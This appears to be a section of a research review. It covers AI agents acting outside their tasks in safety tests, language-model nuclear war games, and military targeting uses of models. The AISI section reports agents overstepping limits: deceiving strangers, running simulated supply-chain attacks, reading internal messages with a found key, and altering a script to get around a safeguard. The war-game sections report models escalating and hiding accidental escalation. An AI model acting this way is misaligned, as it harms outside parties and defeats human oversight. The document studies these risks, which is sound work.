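AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The missing filters explain why nothing blocked an agent from deceiving a stranger while it was trying to solve a puzzle, but they don't explain its propensity to do so in that setting.

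AISI doesn't yet know whether the agent treated the people it contacted as real or as part of the exercise, but the maintainer would have faced the same code either way.

On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation reported similar cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says some of the attempts reported that day compromised outside systems.

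AISI later tested, entirely in simulation, how often agents attempt a supply-chain attack, which compromises a piece of software to reach its users. Nobody asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, again without filters, completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

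These results are the reverse of those in OpenAI's exploit-writing test, where Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never did. Judging by that test alone, Astra would have seemed the safer agent. In a September 9 update to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A larger simulation produced much lower rates. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags at severity three or higher for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra used a password or key it had found to read a company's internal messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. Astra's rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks may seem negligible to a single user, but a company that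 ran a million similar tasks could expect more than 600 flags.

Rates of unrequested harm in these tests range from zero to 96%, depending on the model, the task and what the testers counted. Hard or impossible tasks, long runs and missing safeguards all seem to make misbehaviour more likely. Researchers chose several of these conditions to see what the models could do.

### Who writes the reports

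AI developers wrote many of the accounts of these incidents, and they may benefit from making their models look powerful. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe about the Hugging Face intrusion, because the victim had gone to the police before OpenAI came forward. AISI, a government body, published an account of an incident that its own choices had helped to cause. Developers also have an incentive to play incidents down, by blaming an unusual test and reassuring customers, so OpenAI's claims about its product safeguards need outside confirmation.

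The published cases are probably not typical. Most come from developers and testers that record everything an agent does and have staff who can read the records. A small company whose agent damages a supplier's system during routine work may never find out what happened, or may prefer not to publish it.

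## War games with language models as national leaders

Researchers use war games to study how language models act in invented crises. A model plays a national leader or an adviser and picks from options such as sanctions, an invasion or a nuclear strike. The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. The press reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of his games. This is close to what he found, but the figure depends heavily on how the game works and on what he counted.

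### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models as the leaders of eight invented nations in a simulation. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and human national security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. Payne goes further and describes the models as significantly more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues' cautious wording is safer, because the comparison with people may also change with the scenario.

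Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies. Payne also thought earlier tests were too short to show how models handle reputation and learning, so he designed a longer game.

### How Payne's game works

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads and a far larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The scenarios included an alliance that might fall apart, a race for minerals and a government facing overthrow.

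On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent and predicts the opponent's next move. It then publicly signals what it intends and chooses a private action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides commit at the same time, so a model has to anticipate its opponent instead of reacting.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions in words, but the software gave each action a number: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning to the positions held before the crisis, 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

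Accidents can also escalate the conflict. When a model picks any nuclear-level action, even announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons, the software has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one that is one to three steps higher. Only the side that made the move learns that it was an accident.

### What the models did

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side made a move at 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 76% of games, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. The table gives the results by model, with wins excluding games that a model played against itself.

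| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with a move at 450 or above | Games at 850 or above (threats to cities) | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Eight of the 30 actions are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return to its starting positions, which happened 45 times, or about 7% of all choices.

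Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. The rate was lower after moves at 450 or above, which the paper reports as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

The games are good evidence that these models can reason strategically, at least in the practical sense of choosing steps that serve a goal and adjusting them to an opponent. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time. When the stakes were higher, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents didn't adapt even though they could see the pattern in their records. About two-thirds of Claude's predictions fell within 50 points of what its opponent did, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini.

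The reasons the models wrote down may not be the ones that determined their moves. Payne had each model write its assessment before it chose, and passed that text on to the next stage. But in the studies of mathematics questions described earlier, many written steps had almost no effect on the answer. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) mentions a set of Napoleonic war games in which the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before.

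### How deadlines changed the games

Some of Payne's scenarios could run for up to 40 turns, while others ended at a fixed turn between 12 and 20. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, losing all three it played against GPT-5.2.

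On the last turn of the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind. As its reason for the change, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns as the leader of a threatened government, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold on turn 19. GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled, on military targets. An accident then turned them into all-out nuclear war. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but says this may not have been deliberate.

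There were too few games to be confident about the win rates. If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as Claude's would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two results also aren't independent, since each includes the games the models played against each other. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons, from one game in six to eight in eight, which the same calculation puts at about 0.3%.

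But three of the four scenarios with deadlines also steered the models towards nuclear weapons, and the open-ended scenarios contained nothing similar. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. In a third, Alpha was told that it had to rely on nuclear deterrence. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

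The race for minerals is the clearest test of whether deadlines matter, because it has a deadline but its text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 in both of its games in that scenario. In earlier rounds that Payne mentions, nothing enforced the deadline, and GPT-5.2 held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive. Deadlines therefore probably matter, but the evidence comes from very few games.

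### What the rules reward

The side that escalates further gains territory, so the way to win is usually to go higher than the opponent. Conceding means choosing a lower number, which leads to a larger loss. The refusal to concede is therefore much less surprising than it sounds, and a human player who understood the scoring might never have conceded either.

In the game, nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, and if both choose all-out war on the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction. But no one dies, no leader faces an election or a trial, and a side that has destroyed a city can still be declared the winner. Payne compares the models' behaviour with the record since 1945, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. Human leaders in that period faced real consequences, so the fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game, but Payne's study has no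 human players. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, point out that war games give human players a strong bias towards action too.

The briefings may also have influenced the models' behavior. They describe Beta's leader as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk and a style called "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase in its reasoning and called its unpredictability a tool. Some of what Payne presents as Gemini's character may therefore be Gemini playing its assigned role well.

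Payne anticipates this objection in his paper. He replies that a recognisable setting lets models use what they know, that every model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently on identical briefings. This is a good argument that the briefings didn't dictate the outcome, but they may still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

### What the 95% counts

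A figure for whole games makes nuclear use sound more common than a figure for decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had a 9% chance of being a move at 450 or above, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.91^31 ≈ 0.95.

The real decisions weren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model can decline the nuclear option more than nine times in ten and still produce Payne's headline result. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, gives an estimate from Payne's chart that nuclear options made up at most 11% of the most aggressive model's actions.

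Some of those moves were not nuclear strikes. Threatening to destroy cities has a value of 850 and preparing a final strike has a value of 950, so both count as tactical use even if no weapon is used. Payne reports that models made such threats three times before any player had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those threats occurred in three different games and no player later used a nuclear weapon in them, the number of games with actual nuclear use would fall from 20 to 17, or 81% of games.

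The LessWrong critique focuses on the accidents, which could only escalate a conflict. There were 46 of them in 18 of the 21 games, and Payne's totals for each model include the moves they produced. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 and 950, and accidents in the software raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the third game.

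Payne says this clearly in several places, but elsewhere he writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach 1,000, which the critique rightly disputes. The accidents may also have affected who won, since two of GPT-5.2's six victories in games with a deadline came on the turns when an accident raised its move to all-out war.

The models' reactions to accidents are more informative. Payne prompted them to consider telling the other side when an escalation was unintended, but none ever told them. Their opponents then treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, this silence and misreading could turn a technical fault into a war. In this game, though, a player had a reason to keep quiet, because looking reckless could be an advantage.

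### Training texts or objectives

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, but far fewer explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it.

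They also object to treating games between models as evidence about human crises. They argue that such games produce data about language models, while war games exist to study human judgement. Payne partly agrees, since he presents his work as a study of how models reason, but he also hopes models can help analysts explore how real crises might unfold.

League and Dawson instead suspect that the objective given to the models leads them to use nuclear weapons. They ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The countries avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

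This is a striking change, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results can't settle the matter. Unlike in Payne's game, models chose their own goals and had no menu of moves. League and Dawson propose varying these two features separately over a few hundred runs with a single model. They also warn that running one model many times measures its bias precisely but doesn't show how far the model departs from good judgement.

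Payne's games of models against themselves suggest that neither the rules nor the strategic literature in the models' training data fully explains the escalation. Claude's game against a copy of itself reached nuclear use by turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Both games had the same rules, and both models had presumably been trained on much of the same literature.

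### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is a much larger study with no opponent and no reward for winning. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy for it. Seventy-six are about how far a country should escalate, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team produced 9,514 prompts from these scenarios by changing the country and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

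In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force rather than using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear force more often than any other model, but only in 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend not escalating (58%).

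The benchmark supports Payne's finding that models differ. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly in their answers on escalation, though none did on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons. The benchmark also supports his finding that context matters. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

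This study doesn't support the impression that models use nuclear weapons in almost any crisis. But each of its scenarios is a single question, and Payne's models usually escalated over several turns, so its low rate of nuclear use doesn't show what would happen in a long confrontation.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. A model that picked the same option in 84% of runs would produce roughly that figure, so the answers were not necessarily close to random. Still, anyone who asked the same model twice would often get conflicting advice. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options between runs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

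### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in the last of ten rounds against Beta, which has none and cannot retaliate. The first nine rounds are fixed. Launching destroys Beta and guarantees victory. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and doesn't mention civilians or morality.

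Nine models each answered 30 times in every combination of four languages and three situations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched.

| Alpha's situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Japanese made the biggest difference when the strike was not needed to avoid defeat. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate when it was already winning also fell, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese, but it rose to 100% in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

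A poor translation might have caused the difference, so Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha already winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Without the instruction to reason, Sonnet had launched in 40% of the English runs, so the instruction itself also had a large effect.

When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet often mentioned moral costs and human lives, though the prompt did not. Even in English, it launched in only one of the 13 runs where it used such words, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But he chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and the words may accompany a decision without causing it.

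### Different games, different hawks

GPT-5.2 appears in all three of these studies, but its behaviour differs between them. It was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games. In Touchent's game, it launched in all 30 English runs, even when Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch. In the benchmark, none of the eight models, including GPT-5.2, chose a nuclear threat or strike in more than 23% of its answers. Payne suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a looming defeat can override, but that doesn't explain why it would destroy a helpless opponent it had already beaten.

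Claude shows the opposite pattern. Payne calls it a "calculating hawk", but the three Claude models in Touchent's test were the most restrained of the nine. The difference may come from the models, which were newer than the one Payne used, or from the task, which was also different. Someone who used one of these games to choose the safer model could easily pick the more dangerous one for another.

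In Touchent's study, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, declined to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When he presented the same decision as a move in an academic board game, all nine models answered. The refusals depended on how the question was framed, much as refusals in chat often failed to carry over to tool calls.

The models may have answered because they recognized that the exercise was a game. A person who sinks a friend's ships in a board game hasn't shown a readiness to sink real ones. But we can't assume that models would be gentler if they believed the situation was real, since the blackmail test described earlier suggested the opposite.

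### From player to adviser

Few people propose to let a language model decide on a nuclear strike, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of that decision. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions. In his own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he expects armies to soon use models in combat decisions at lower levels of escalation.

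Planners may also use models to imitate an enemy. George Mason University's National Security Institute tried this in an exercise about NATO and the Arctic, which it describes in *Playing the Adversary* (2026). Human experts usually play the enemy in such exercises, but they are expensive and hard to find in large numbers. A model is cheaper but useful only if it behaves like the country it represents. If the simulated enemy never concedes only because of the model or the rules of the game, a planner who relies on it might miss a chance to settle a real crisis.

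A more capable model used as an adviser could be better at anticipating an opponent but just as sensitive to how a request is framed. An officer who asks for advice has to set a deadline, choose a language, describe the enemy and decide which options to list. Changes like these altered the models' choices in at least one of these studies, sometimes from almost never launching to almost always. None of the studies measured how often a human commander would follow the advice, or notice that a different wording would have produced the opposite recommendation.

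## Language models in weapons and military targeting

A commander who asks a language model for advice still has to give the order. Armies can also give models a more direct role in an attack. Suppose an army suspects that a truck is carrying enemy missiles. A model could summarise the intelligence reports that mention the truck, propose it as a target, direct a drone towards it, or decide to fire. These four roles require different skills and leave different decisions to people.

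Most military AI systems are not language models. Image-recognition software has helped analysts find targets for years, and some air-defence guns could fire automatically long before anyone trained a language model. A report that "AI" was used in an attack therefore doesn't establish that a language model was used.

### Summaries and target lists

Language models are already common in military paperwork. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports the US Defense Department's claim that 1.5 million of its roughly 3.5 million staff had used commercial models through its internal site by June 2026, up from 80,000 in December. Staff use them for tasks such as writing personnel evaluations and award citations. In May, the department also announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use", which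 covers much more than paperwork.

The best-known American targeting system, Maven, began in 2017 as an image-recognition project. It doesn't need a language model to detect and identify objects in images and video or to direct analysts to unusual activity. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these functions.

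Palantir later built software around Maven that combines many kinds of intelligence, and added Anthropic's Claude to it. In March 2026, The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the system, that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets for the American campaign in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. If this is accurate, a language model has helped propose targets in a war. The article doesn't establish how much of each proposal came from Claude and how much from image recognition or existing databases, or how many proposals officers rejected. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that month that AI tools helped his staff sort through data but that people always made the final decision on what to shoot.

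Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The article doesn't specify Claude's role, which could have been anything from translating documents to planning the raid.

A strike during the Iran war hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The use of Maven in the same campaign is not evidence that it proposed this target. To attribute the strike to AI, investigators would have to establish where the coordinates came from, who checked them and what information those people had.

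### A demonstration with armed drones

In February 2026, Wired described a demonstration by Scout AI, an American start-up, at a military base in California. A person gave the system a written order to send out a ground vehicle and destroy a blue truck with drones. A language model with more than 100 billion parameters interpreted the order and passed instructions to smaller models on the vehicle and the drones. Once a drone found the truck, its onboard model directed it to fly at the truck and detonate an explosive charge.

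The person had chosen the target by describing it, but the software had to decide which object matched the description and when to attack, so the demonstration came close to the fourth role. It also shows that a language model can pass orders to armed machines, just as it can to the garden valve at the start of this report. Scout AI had an interest in showing that its product worked, and a system that often fails could still succeed once on a chosen site. The demonstration therefore doesn't establish how often the system would succeed, or what it would do if there were two blue trucks or a family parked beside the right one.

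According to Wired, the large model was an open one with its restrictions removed. Refusal training therefore offered no protection, and a commercial developer's terms of use wouldn't have applied.

None of these accounts describes a language model deciding to fire in combat. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, some conflict zones already have armed drones that can strike targets independently, but image recognition alone can give a drone that ability.

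### The Accountability Office's review

The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a report by the broadcaster NPR, summarises the answers:

- Officials on six projects had identified risks in using the system in operations.
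- Officials on four projects said the requirements were not aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI, known as tenets.
- Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Any targeting tool carries risks, so the six teams that had found some may have been more careful than the four that hadn't. The monitoring result is more worrying, because a system that works in tests can still fail after the enemy changes its camouflage or the software receives an update. The other seven officials said that monitoring would take place.

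EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025, before the Iran war, although the case summaries include information up to March 2026. The GAO warned against using the ten projects to judge how common these problems are across the department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The review provides evidence of gaps in supervision but not of accidents, and its figures don't separate language models from other kinds of AI.

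The office responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give its responsible AI council a charter, but had done neither by October 22.

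The department's leaders had made speed the priority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". In a strategy that month, he called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow the model to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

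Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. That fits the evidence that models often fail at long tasks a skilled person can do. The company also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

The government's main argument is that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote (reported by MeriTalk). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations. An officer who has built a plan around a model needs to know that it will work when the plan is carried out, and shouldn't have to consult the supplier's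 lawyers first.

The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the disagreement is about who can enforce the limit and whether a later government could drop it. But Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those wider restrictions would affect far more military work than a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

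The courts have reached different results because the government relied on two laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California overturned the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record supporting its actions "slim".

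On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the majority didn't require hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

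In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until a court changes the ruling, defence contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but they may use it elsewhere, and other government agencies can still work with Anthropic.

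### Why refusals don't set the limits

A person who asks Claude in a chat window to plan an air strike may well get a refusal, but that shows very little about what Claude does on a military network. Proposing a target can consist of requests that look like office work, such as merging two lists of buildings, finding their coordinates, and sorting the result by importance, which can be requested without mentioning a bomb.

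The department also continued to use Claude in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. The designation then changed who could use the model but did not change its weights. Michael said in November that the department no longer used Claude for war activities.

Refusals did play a part in the court case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government argued that people could die if the model refused during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. A refusal can therefore obstruct a military user, at least for a while. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems.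 Because the supplier can remove such a limit at the customer's request, the limit depends on what the two have agreed.

The government had also claimed that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but abandoned that claim. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and its ability, in theory, to offer updates. If Anthropic can't alter a model already running on a classified network, it probably can't stop a forbidden use there either, and it might not find out about one. It could withhold the next version or go to court, but that would be too late to prevent a particular attack.

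OpenAI also sets its limits by contract. In a statement of July 8, 2026, the company said that its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

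The scope of that promise depends on the contract. The wording that OpenAI published in February banned independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The July statement has no such condition. If the condition remains in the contract, the department could narrow the ban by changing its own policy. Neither version clearly prevents a model from ranking targets for an officer to approve, because the officer would still direct the weapon.

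OpenAI also said in February that its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons. A drone without a connection therefore couldn't use the model, however anyone reads the contract. But a connected drone could still receive instructions from the model, and other companies can put open models on board, as Scout AI did.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again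 before deployment.

Under the directive, a commander may exercise judgement by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on. Nobody has to approve each shot, although people often assume that the directive requires a human in the loop. Software that only proposes targets seems to fall outside the main definitions, even if officers approve nearly everything it suggests. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

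The 2023 wording of the directive may no longer be in force. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. That period ended in September.

In April, the US armed forces revised their targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg, which reviewed the text, reports that the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the possibility that future wars will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can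 be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing current practice.

In October, Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use them. The American wording covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision, so it should apply to some of the analysis a president relies on as well as to the launch. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are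 political, and no inspector verifies them. They also don't ensure that a leader with ten minutes to decide would question a machine's warning.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries discussed one for a week in Geneva in November 2026, under a 128-member convention on conventional weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026). Decisions required consensus, so any country could block an agreement. The countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians, still apply to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon.

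### Speed, jamming and responsibility

Supporters of more autonomy argue that people are too slow. If several missiles are approaching a ship, a sailor who has to approve each interception may not finish in time. An army that waits for approval may also lose to one that doesn't. Both arguments appear in the new American targeting doctrine, which cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI.

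Another reason is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, leaving the drone useless unless it can continue alone. Machines can also go where an army would otherwise have to send soldiers. Some supporters add that software doesn't panic or seek revenge, so it might harm fewer civilians.

These arguments are strongest for defending a ship against missiles, where the targets are easy to distinguish and few civilians are nearby. They are weaker reasons to use a large language model, which usually runs in a data centre that a jammed drone can't reach. Conventional software can also track a missile in less time than a language model takes to write a sentence. A language model is more useful for interpreting a general order or dealing with something unexpected, but its mistakes are also hard to predict in those situations.

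Critics of autonomous weapons object first that models behave unpredictably. In the war games described earlier, models' choices changed with the deadline or the language of the prompt, and in other tests agents acted outside their assigned tasks. An enemy will also create unfamiliar conditions, for example by disguising a launcher as an ambulance. If thousands of weapons run the same model, one misleading pattern could cause the same error in all of them, whereas a human pilot's mistake usually affects one aircraft.

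Responsibility is harder to assign when no person chose the target. The commander may have had good reason to trust the weapon, its programmers didn't know where it would operate, and a court can't try software. Supporters of these weapons can reply that whoever activates one is responsible for what it does, as with a missile that misses. That argument works if the commander could have foreseen roughly what the weapon would do, but it becomes less convincing as the weapon covers a larger area, operates for longer and has a wider range of possible targets.

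### Whether a person's approval is enough

A human in the loop can answer both objections by catching the mistake and taking responsibility for the decision, but only if that person can disagree with the machine for good reasons and actually does.

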